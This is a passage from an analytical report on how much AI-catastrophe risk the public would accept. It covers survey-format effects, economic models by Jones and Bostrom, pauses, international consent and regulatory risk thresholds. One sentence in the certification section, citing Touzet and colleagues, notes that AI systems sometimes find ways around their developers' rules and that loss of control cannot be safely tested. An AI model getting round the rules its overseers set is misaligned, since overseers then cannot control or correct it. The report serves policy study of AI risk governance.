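Using the 2026 panel's median estimate, the first column would be 2 if AI progresses slowly and 10 if it progresses rapidly. None of these figures comes close to justifying the claim that the gap is "4,000 times bigger than you think". But a gap of 2 to 12 is not reassuring, because the risk would have to fall by between a half and nine-tenths before the median respondent accepted it. For someone whose limit is 0.1%, the gap is ten times wider.

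The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by a factor of six. The public's two answers, aviation-level safety and a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, differ by a factor of 720. Finding out which answer people mean would therefore do more to settle the size of the gap between the public's limit and the experts' estimates than getting the forecasters to agree.

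## How much do the answers depend on how the question is put?

The Australians who wanted AI to be as safe as flying, but would also accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, may hold one limit that neither question captured well, or may have had no limit until a pollster asked for one. To find out, researchers would need to ask randomly chosen groups about their limit in different formats, which nobody seems to have done for AI. The available tests of question format concern how likely people think extinction is, and most date from 2023.

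Opinion has probably changed since then. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned that AI could threaten human survival, against 46% in the closest 2023 question. The old polls are therefore a poor guide to current American opinion, but they still show how much a change of format, order or wording can affect answers.

### One group, two answers

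The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the results in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

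The team then showed the same people eight or ten events with known odds, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Noetel gives the same risk for a single flight.

At 2%, the expected deaths from AI come to about 2.2 million a year until 2100, or 14,000 times the number of people who die in airliners. At 1 in 30 million, they come to fewer than four a year, or a fortieth of the number who die in airliners. So the same respondents appear to think AI is either far more dangerous than flying or much safer, depending on how they were asked to answer.

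The list of rare events may have pulled people's answers down, so the lower figure is not necessarily the better one, even though people had more information when they gave it. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may be using the lowest number available to express that the risk is very small.

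Asking for a percentage probably pushes estimates up, because people tend to think in whole numbers between 1 and 99. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

Reference events can also help. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 he gave as the answer. This is one person answering one question, and researchers can check the answer against death records, which they can't do for extinction. At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not yet tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how much the percentage scale had also affected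 their estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

A limit question would have the same problem. Someone who wants to say "almost no risk" might type 1 into a "%" box, because it is the smallest whole number above zero, and a million into a "1 in" box. The two limits would differ by a factor of 10,000, even though the person meant the same thing by both.

### Words and percentages

Two polls by the research group Rethink Priorities show a milder version of this effect. In April 2023, the group asked 2,444 US adults to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI in words (Elsey and Moss 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). In early June, it asked another 2,407 adults for a percentage. An April poll by the company YouGov also used words but gave no time frame for extinction.

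| Poll in 2023 | Period | Answers in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | None stated | Words | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Next 10 years | Words | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Next 50 years | Words | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, June | By 2100 | Percentages | Median 15%, mean 26% |

Rethink Priorities notes in its June report that 66% of adults had called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in April. In June, only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. If opinion did not change between April and June, at least four in five of those who said "not at all likely" would have given a number above zero. The most common answer in June was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, so the "typical" American's estimate depends on which measure is used.

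Part of the difference comes from the time periods. If the annual chance is constant, 15% by 2100 means about 2% over the next ten years, which many people would call "not at all likely". Over 50 years it means 10%, which is harder to dismiss. The June report does not give the period for its 66%, but it is probably ten years.

Opinion could also have shifted in the weeks between the polls. The June questionnaire showed people a recent statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Seeing this first may have raised some answers. But both polls also asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, and the share who worried little or not at all fell only slightly, from 72% in April to 68% in June. A sudden rise in alarm is therefore unlikely to explain the difference,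 most of which probably comes from the scale and the time period.

Elsey and Moss also asked respondents how many other Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, on the idea that people who are embarrassed by their own view will still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some people may have hidden their fears, but respondents may also have overestimated other people's. Nobody has asked respondents to guess how much risk others would accept. Embarrassment could matter more there, since people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they would accept a 5% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a longer life.

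### Order and presupposition

Dietterich objected in Scientific American that questions about extinction take the danger for granted, and YouGov ran something close to a test of that objection on the public.

YouGov's first poll, of 20,810 US adults in April 2023, asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. Before that, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in AI development, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that these earlier questions led respondents towards alarm. YouGov repeated the poll later that month with 1,000 adult citizens and moved the pause question to the end. The second poll first asked about the end of humanity in general, then listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. It asked only those who did not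 choose "impossible" how concerned they were.

| Concern that AI will end the human race | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 28% |

The changes made no detectable difference, which weakens the objection as far as the public is concerned. The second poll changed several things at once, so two large effects could have cancelled out, but it would be quite a coincidence for them to cancel to within a point.

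The second poll also found that naming a cause of extinction can raise concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 66% when it named nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried that humanity will end. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern among AI researchers. People might therefore accept less risk from a named cause than from extinction in general, or at least say they would.

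"Somewhat concerned" is also a low threshold. A quarter of the same respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, and one in ten were that concerned about all nine causes. So the 46% who were concerned about AI include some people who would express concern about anything on a list.

### Buttons and sliders

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compares ways of entering a probability. In four rounds, roughly 570 Americans estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button marked with a range, such as 5–25%, then read an argument about the danger and answered again.

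People who used buttons gave much lower first answers. The researchers suspect that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. This suggests that a pollster who offered 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% as acceptable limits would move people towards the middle of that list, and that a list running down to 1 in a billion would move them lower. SARA's trade question offered only one figure, 1%, which may have led people to think that 1% is a realistic level of risk.

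Individual answers in the survey were also unstable. In the main round, 35% of people changed their number within minutes, with 20% raising it and 15% lowering it. People using a slider changed their answers most, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same point twice. As a control, some people read an argument that humanity should fear AI because it might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments.

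AI Impacts calls its survey "small and scrappy", and the researchers did not check their analysis carefully. Reading an argument raised the average forecast by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small next to the average of 24%. But if people's limits also moved by about a point, the shift would be larger than most of the limits discussed in this report, including Ruth's 0.01%.

Errors also matter more near the end of a scale. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect" that makes people overestimate low probabilities. The paper discusses judgements of likelihood, but the effect would probably also raise strict limits on acceptable risk, since careless answers near zero can err only upward.

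### What a zero can mean

When people are asked how likely extinction is, zero is the least worried answer. In June 2023, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, and in YouGov's second poll 10% called it impossible. These similar shares suggest that roughly a tenth of Americans ruled it out at the time, whichever way the question was worded.

Zero is the strictest possible answer to a limit question, but people might give it for different reasons. One respondent has thought about it and believes that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity. Another objects to the question, perhaps because he thinks AI companies should not be bargaining over lives. Ruth, whose limit is 0.01%, may choose zero only because the slider moves in steps of 1%.

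Economists face this problem when they ask households how much they would pay to protect a river. Some people who love the river answer "nothing" because they think the polluter should pay. Economists call these answers protest zeros. They usually ask people who answer zero why they did so, and often analyse the protests separately from the answers of people who do not value the river.

Rounding could be the biggest problem in a poll on extinction. Suppose 60% of people have a maximum acceptable risk between 1 in a million and 0.4%, and everybody rounds their answer to the nearest whole percentage. The median answer would be zero, and newspapers could report that most people would accept no risk, although nobody in that 60% held that view.

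A pollster can sort out most of these cases with two more questions. The first would ask everyone who answered zero whether they would accept a 1 in a billion chance of extinction. Most people who had rounded down to zero would say yes. The second would ask those who still said no for their reasons, which should separate people who object to gambling on principle from people who reject the survey's premise. The distinction matters because making AI safe enough would satisfy Ruth but not someone who refuses every gamble.

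### Whether people believe the benefit

Some of SARA's respondents may have refused the trade because they doubted that AI could add 20 years to their lives or solve climate change. People's views of AI's benefits seem to depend heavily on how pollsters describe AI. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Elsey and Moss asked a similar question three months later and got 48%. They point out that Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile robots to mind. Their survey also offered finer gradations of good and harm, and the samples were different. Whatever the cause, the gap is far too large to be sampling error. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* lists the varied and shifting concept of AI as one of the basic difficulties of this research.

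The same trade might therefore get much more support if the pollster first describes AI that finds new medicines than if they describe AI that thinks for itself. The pollster could get a different limit without changing the 1% or the 20 years.

Pollsters could partly fix this problem by asking, after the trade question, how likely respondents think it is that AI would deliver the benefit, and then reporting the results separately for those who believe it would. If half the believers still refused a 1% risk, that would be much stronger evidence than the same result from a group that included doubters.

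### Safer than a human driver

The 94% who want AI to match aviation's safety might be reacting specifically to extinction, or they might demand exceptional safety from any machine that takes over a human task. Surveys on self-driving cars suggest the second explanation.

In 2019 the Chinese researcher Peng Liu and two colleagues published a survey of 499 people in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Each respondent judged whether different rates of traffic risk were acceptable, either for self-driving cars or for human drivers. The researchers compared the risk levels at which the two were equally accepted, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before people would tolerate them. Half of respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

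In 2021 the psychologist Azim Shariff and colleagues reported three studies with 4,566 participants, which also found that people wanted self-driving cars to be extremely safe before they would adopt them. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver does not seem safer to them than driving themselves.

People in these surveys wanted self-driving cars to be more than twice as safe as human drivers, even though a car twice as safe would save lives and human extinction was not at stake. Demands for much greater safety are therefore not unique to AI catastrophe, and the 94% may reflect attitudes to machines in general as much as attitudes to extinction.

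The demand can still be rational, because a passenger in a self-driving car gives up control, and people have long accepted more risk from activities they control. Liu's respondents also set a standard more than 20 times stricter for a car they would be happy with than for one they would tolerate. SARA's respondents may have made the same distinction for AI, although the gap between their answers is much larger.

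The analogy with driving fails because AI catastrophe has no known baseline. Drivers have a sense of how dangerous roads are, and governments count the deaths. An AI catastrophe has no human equivalent with a known rate, so a respondent's wish for AI to be "five times safer" can't be converted into an acceptable level of risk.

### What survives a change of wording

A defender of the polls could accept all this and reply that people would still refuse a large risk, however the question is put. Someone who gives her limit as 0.1% on one form and 1 in a million on another would turn down a 5% chance of extinction on both. That may be enough for many political purposes.

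The 2023 polls on pausing AI development somewhat support this reply. In its second poll, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent to one of three wordings, and Elsey and Moss used a fourth.

| Poll in April 2023 | What respondents read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, citing "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
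| YouGov, second poll | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same text as in the first poll | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same text, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss | Some technology leaders want a pause and others disagree | 51% | 25% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version of the question, but the size of the majority varied. Support for identical text was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, perhaps because the open letter had just been in the news. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but only about 330 people saw each wording, so the margin of error on the difference between two wordings is about 7 points, and the test could not have detected a modest effect.

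Comparative judgements also seem to be more stable than absolute ones. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 400 US voters rated the dangers of AI as more likely and more harmful than 120 AI experts did. Yet both groups considered threats to civilisation less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical harms.

None of these polls asked about acceptable limits, so the reply rests on an analogy. Respondents would give up very little in a six-month pause, and they may support it without holding any firm view about extinction. Elsey and Moss themselves warn that questions on such a new subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked. Made-up opinions can also be consistent, since most people tend to choose the cautious option.

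The reply would be much stronger if the ratio between a respondent's forecast and her limit were the same in both formats. For example, her forecast might be ten times her limit in percentages and still ten times her limit in the "1 in X" format, although both numbers are far lower in the second. The format would then distort both answers equally, and the ratio would show that she thinks the risk is far too high. Nobody has checked whether this happens. It would also not fix the comparison in the previous section, which compares the public's answer to a question about flying with forecasts that experts gave as percentages.

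### A survey that could tell

A better survey would use the basic method of Liu and his colleagues, which doesn't require respondents to come up with a number themselves. Each person would see one probability of extinction by 2100, drawn at random from nine values in tenfold steps between 10% and 1 in a billion, and say whether they would accept it for a stated benefit. With 3,600 respondents, 400 would see each value, giving a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points on each result.

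If the share of people accepting the trade rose steadily as the risk fell, the risk at which half accepted would be the median limit for that trade. If about half accepted at every risk from 10% down to 1 in a billion, people would be reacting to the idea of a gamble, not its size. In that case, a pollster could report that half the public refuses to gamble with extinction, but could not put a number on anyone's limit.

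Two more randomly chosen groups would name the highest chance they would accept, one as a percentage and the other as "1 in X". If the two medians were within a factor of ten of each other, that would suggest people already had a rough limit in mind before the survey. If they differed by a factor anywhere near 600,000, that would mean the answer format was determining the limits they gave. Everyone should also forecast the risk in the same format as their limit, to test whether the ratio between the two stays steady across formats.

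Karger suggests testing the formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and choosing the one that produces the most accurate estimates. This would show which format people understand best, but people who understand a small probability still have to decide how much risk to accept.

The researchers should interview the same people again a few weeks later, because someone whose limit changes a hundredfold in two weeks does not have a firm limit. Giving half of them a new format the second time would separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

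Finally, some respondents, chosen at random, could spend a weekend questioning experts who disagree about the danger and the benefits. The organisers would need to take care over what participants hear. In AI Impacts' first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their forecast and 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, forecasts went up on balance. Giving two groups differently balanced briefings would show how much the material affects the final answers. Even 150 participants, with a margin of error of about 8 points, would be enough to tell whether most people who answer zero move to a small positive limit after time to think.

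## Should the public's stated limit decide how much AI risk is allowed?

Noetel uses the Australian answers to argue for stricter regulation. A more ambitious argument would let the public's limit decide whether developers may go ahead at all:

1. People who bear a risk that others impose on them should have a say in its size.
2. Surveys show how large a risk of AI catastrophe the public would accept.
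3. Experts put the risk higher than that.
4. So developers should not build more advanced AI until the risk falls to the public's limit.

The third premise holds on most readings of the SARA answers, whether the gap is a factor of two or of several thousand. The first two premises need more defence, and so does the step to the conclusion, because people can have a say without making the final decision.

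### A say or a veto

Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them. If each pedestrian could refuse, nobody could drive, so having a say in an imposed risk can't mean having a personal veto. The problem is harder with extinction, because everyone faces the same risk. Suppose Ruth would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and her neighbour would accept 1 in 100. If the government allows more risk than Ruth would accept, she bears a risk she has refused, and if it allows less than her neighbour would, he may go without benefits he thought worth the danger.

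A majority vote would set the limit at the median, the highest risk that half the people would accept. But many countries require more than a majority for changes that are hard to undo, such as amending a constitution, and extinction can't be undone at all. If two-thirds of people had to agree, the limit would be lower, perhaps ten or a thousand times lower. SARA's trade question gives some idea of the median but doesn't show the two-thirds limit. Even if a survey measured both, a government would still have to decide which voting rule to use.

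Refusing one risk can expose people to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and that superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. If he is right, some people would die because the majority insisted on a near-zero limit.

One reply is that developers would be responsible for the deaths in an AI catastrophe, whereas nobody is responsible for most deaths from old age. Many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to save, and HSE's stricter limits for imposed risks fit that view. But it only justifies giving extra weight to the deaths AI might cause, not ignoring the deaths it might prevent.

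### Unconsidered answers

The second premise is that people have a limit that surveys can find. Forecasts of extinction from the same respondents fell 600,000-fold when researchers changed the answer format, and limits may be just as unstable. If they are, a regulator who wrote one into law would be enforcing a number that depends on how the questionnaire was designed.

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation don't take their risk limits directly from polls. They answer to elected governments, choose a number themselves and publish it, and voters can object. Supporters of using the public's limit could propose something similar for AI. Officials would use surveys to learn roughly what the public wants, for example that AI should be as safe as flying and that nobody should gamble with extinction, and then turn this into a limit. This version avoids the objection but gives officials a lot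 of discretion. One official could read "as safe as flying" as a limit of 1 in 720,000 by 2100, and another could treat it as a vague wish for caution.

A panel of randomly chosen citizens could do some of the translating instead, as one did for abortion law in Ireland. Starting in late 2016, 99 citizens spent five weekends hearing from lawyers, doctors and campaigners. They recommended ending the constitutional ban, which voters did in a 2018 referendum. An AI panel would have to judge small probabilities, which are harder to grasp than the legal rules the Irish panel chose between, but its members would have days to think about a question that survey respondents answer in seconds.

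If governments ignore the public's answers, developers will go on choosing the limit, and developers profit when it is high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governments cannot leave risk tolerances to industry alone, because appetites for risk differ so much between sectors, institutions and countries. Although the public has thought about the question less than developers have, its answers deserve some weight because its lives are at risk.

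### What a strict limit would cost

A limit near zero would forbid things that people want. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify.

In the first version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a fixed chance of extinction each year people use it. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, another year of AI brings an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and a gain of 10%, so people should keep using it. As they get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

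How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. If every doubling of consumption adds as much satisfaction as the one before, they should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If every doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, and accept a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, because the first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of their consumption, while the gain would be only 10%. Jones says he made up both annual risks as illustrations.

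The second version treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when people adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, with and without AI also halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
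|---|---|---|
| About as much satisfaction as the last | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, wealth alone justifies little risk. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption overnight, the limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because money can buy only so much satisfaction. Longer lives would raise the limits much more, because years gained through medicine can directly offset years lost in a catastrophe.

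Half of SARA's respondents would accept less risk than Jones's model allows under any of these assumptions. They refused a 1% chance of a catastrophe that might not be extinction, even though the benefits offered included longer lives.

Bostrom's figures are higher still. He counts only the life expectancy of people who are already alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, their average life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, the same as SARA offered, which makes the acceptable risk 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

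The people who refused SARA's trade were probably weighing more than their own life expectancy. In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons why what people say may differ from their narrow self-interest. They may love their grandchildren, care about future generations, misjudge the risk, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

Only some of the reasons behind the public's strict limit are mistakes. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that ordinary people want the world not to end and want their children to be happy. The reply was that people also want their parents to be happy, which favours developing superintelligence faster. That answers the point about children but not the wish for the world to survive. If people value humanity's survival for its own sake, a model that gives it no such value can't show that their limit is too strict.

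Bostrom notes that his probability could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his calculation would justify a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would be horrified by that plan. Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his model, which treats killing a tenth of the population the same as a 10% chance of extinction. He says many people would see a difference, and that this could justify stricter limits.

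### Later instead of never

The calculations so far compare launching AI with never having it. Someone with a strict limit might only want to wait until AI is safer, like the 80% of SARA's respondents who supported a ten-year delay. In that case, the only harm from the limit is what people lose during the wait.

Bostrom gives a formula for the case where the risk falls by the same proportion every year. In SARA's delay question, the risk falls from 5% to 0.5% in ten years, and the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately. People alive today would live 1,330 more years on average after an immediate launch and 1,094 after the wait.

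The result depends on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, or 22% over the decade. That rate matches an average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it overstates deaths in the early years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, so about 8% of people would die in ten years. Someone alive today would then have about a 92% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 95% for an immediate launch. If the risk started at 10% and fell to 1%, waiting would be slightly better, with a 91% chance of survival compared with 90%.

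So the 80% are not obviously misjudging their own interests. At realistic death rates, the delay does the average person little harm, and anyone who gives even modest weight to humanity's survival should prefer it. The case for waiting would be weaker if safety research progressed more slowly than in SARA's question.

Jones also says that waiting may be best if it makes AI safer, though he leaves this out of his model. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is best under some assumptions where it previously was not.

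Bostrom does not claim that his results settle policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. He suggests moving quickly towards superintelligence, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely, when researchers can test the real system. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, counts his own chance of reaching 65 among the things at stake.

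### One country's answer

Even a perfect survey of Australians, who make up about a third of 1% of the world's population, couldn't show that anyone else consents to the risk, and people in poorer countries might well choose differently. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because extra money matters more to them. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable and AI carries a 2% annual risk of extinction, the model implies that the average American should refuse AI altogether, while someone who consumes a tenth as much should accept 13 years of AI, with a total extinction risk of 23%.

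This assumes that poor people would share in the growth, which they may doubt. They also have less protection against smaller disasters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. Poorer countries might therefore accept a higher risk of extinction than Australia but a lower risk of economic damage.

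A defender of the argument can reply that Australians don't need anyone's permission to refuse a risk, but that is true only of risks confined to Australia. Australia can't refuse the risk of human extinction for itself alone. A veto for every country would let the most cautious one decide for the world. The present situation is closer to each country regulating only its own developers, which lets the most reckless country decide.

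Other industries have partly solved this problem through international standards. Touzet and colleagues ask whether AI needs its own version of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets safety standards for airlines, or of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body could commission the same survey in many countries, so that no single country's survey stood in for everyone's. It would still have to choose a voting rule, and governments might ignore the result.

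No survey can include future people. They would lose everything in an extinction, so counting them seems to call for a stricter limit. Jones finds that when AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as he gives the future more weight. When AI also halves the death rate, he finds the opposite, with acceptable risks above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy longer lives. But that result again compares developing AI now with never developing it. If our grandchildren could develop the same medicine more safely, future people would lose little if we waited and would gain a much better chance of existing.

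Someone defending *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in an online thread notes that voters and governments care little about people in future millennia, or even about living people in other countries. If that is true, it is a reason to distrust a limit set by one country's voters, since they are likely to allow too much risk.

### Proving that a system is safe enough

If the world agreed on a limit of one in a million, no developer could currently show that its system met it. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers to AI. They conclude that analysts should estimate the risk in broad bands, such as factors of ten, because there is too little history for more precise estimates. They also say that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

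Touzet and colleagues give several reasons why AI is harder to certify than a reactor. Nuclear engineers can list the serious accidents a plant must survive, such as the sudden loss of its coolant, and show that it would survive each one. General-purpose AI can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can list all the serious accidents it might cause. AI systems also sometimes find ways around the rules their developers give them, and developers can't safely run a test in which they lose control of a system.

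If nobody can verify that an AI system meets a numerical limit on risk, that could be a reason to give up on such limits or a reason to stop building AI. Regulators in dangerous industries usually put the burden of proof on the operator. The US Navy is especially strict. Touzet and colleagues report that its programme for keeping submarines watertight does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. To certify a submarine, engineers must produce measurements and test results showing that the hull meets the requirements. If governments treated advanced AI the same way, a limit of one in a million would amount to a ban until researchers learned how to produce such evidence.

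Someone who opposes a ban could point out that regulators licensed commercial nuclear plants for years before the first systematic estimate of the chance of a reactor accident was made in 1975. But the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania involved a combination of equipment failures and human errors that the methods used before that estimate had struggled to foresee. The industry survived and regulators learned from the accident, which would not be possible after human extinction.

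Rough estimates may still be enough to enforce a limit, depending on how strict it is. If an estimate is reliable only to within a factor of ten, the superforecasters' 2% chance of catastrophe does not clearly exceed a limit of 1%, but it does clearly exceed Ruth's limit of 0.01%. A strict limit can therefore be easier to apply than a loose one while the estimated risk remains high.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that a limit would also give developers an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. A company that must show a risk below 1 in 10,000 can probably find assumptions that give 1 in 20,000. Regulators would need independent analysts to check the calculations, as Touzet and colleagues propose.

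### Who sets the limit now

Developers mostly set the limits on their own systems, and they rarely express them as probabilities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies mainly use capability thresholds. For example, a company decides that a model able to give serious help with making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. Such a threshold is easier to test than a probability, but it doesn't measure how likely a disaster is, which also depends on who wants to cause one and what other obstacles they face.

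The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves most of the choice with developers. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and signing is voluntary. Signatories must explain in advance how they will decide whether a large-scale risk is acceptable. They define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and should go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code also calls on them to model these risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. It sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so a company could sign in good faith and still accept a risk that most of the public would refuse.

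Companies don't seem to be asking the public, to judge from one assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they consult the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. One company scored zero because the assessors found no evidence that it had asked the public what level of risk would be acceptable or sought a regulator's view. It also scored zero for explaining why its tolerance for risk might differ from other industries' norms.

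Many experts would rather not leave the decision to companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set risk thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or release as soon as it crossed one.

Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which regulators would decide whether to allow a release by checking developers' risk estimates against society's limit. They leave open whether the estimates would be public. They also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove these harms cannot happen. That requirement would suit poll respondents who accept no risk of extinction, though no developer could currently provide that proof.

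*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues more cautiously that limits on risk should inform decisions but not settle them. Regulators would use the limits to help choose capability thresholds. Suppose society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI helps someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. If analysts estimated that a model able to coach a beginner through making a virus would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, regulators would require safeguards that bring it back down to 1 in 10,000 before anyone releases the model. They would adjust the threshold if the estimate seemed unreliable or the model had great medical value.

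A survey answer used this way doesn't need to be precise, because it would only help the regulator choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and other evidence would inform the rest of the decision. The objection that people haven't thought carefully about their answers would also be much weaker, because no decision would depend on a single poll.

A regulator would still have to divide the public's limit among companies. Ruth's 1 in 10,000 covers all AI, so if ten developers each imposed a risk that large, the total would be about ten times what she accepts. Many companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total could creep upwards unnoticed, since each company can say that its model is hardly more dangerous than the last one. A limit on the total risk would prevent this.

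Researchers have proposed giving the public a formal role in deciding how much AI risk is acceptable, for example through panels of people with different stakes in AI. Ziosi and colleagues mention this mainly for harms such as discrimination, which are hard to capture in tests of a model's abilities. They say affected members of the public should help define acceptable risk, but that methods for involving them systematically remain limited or little used.
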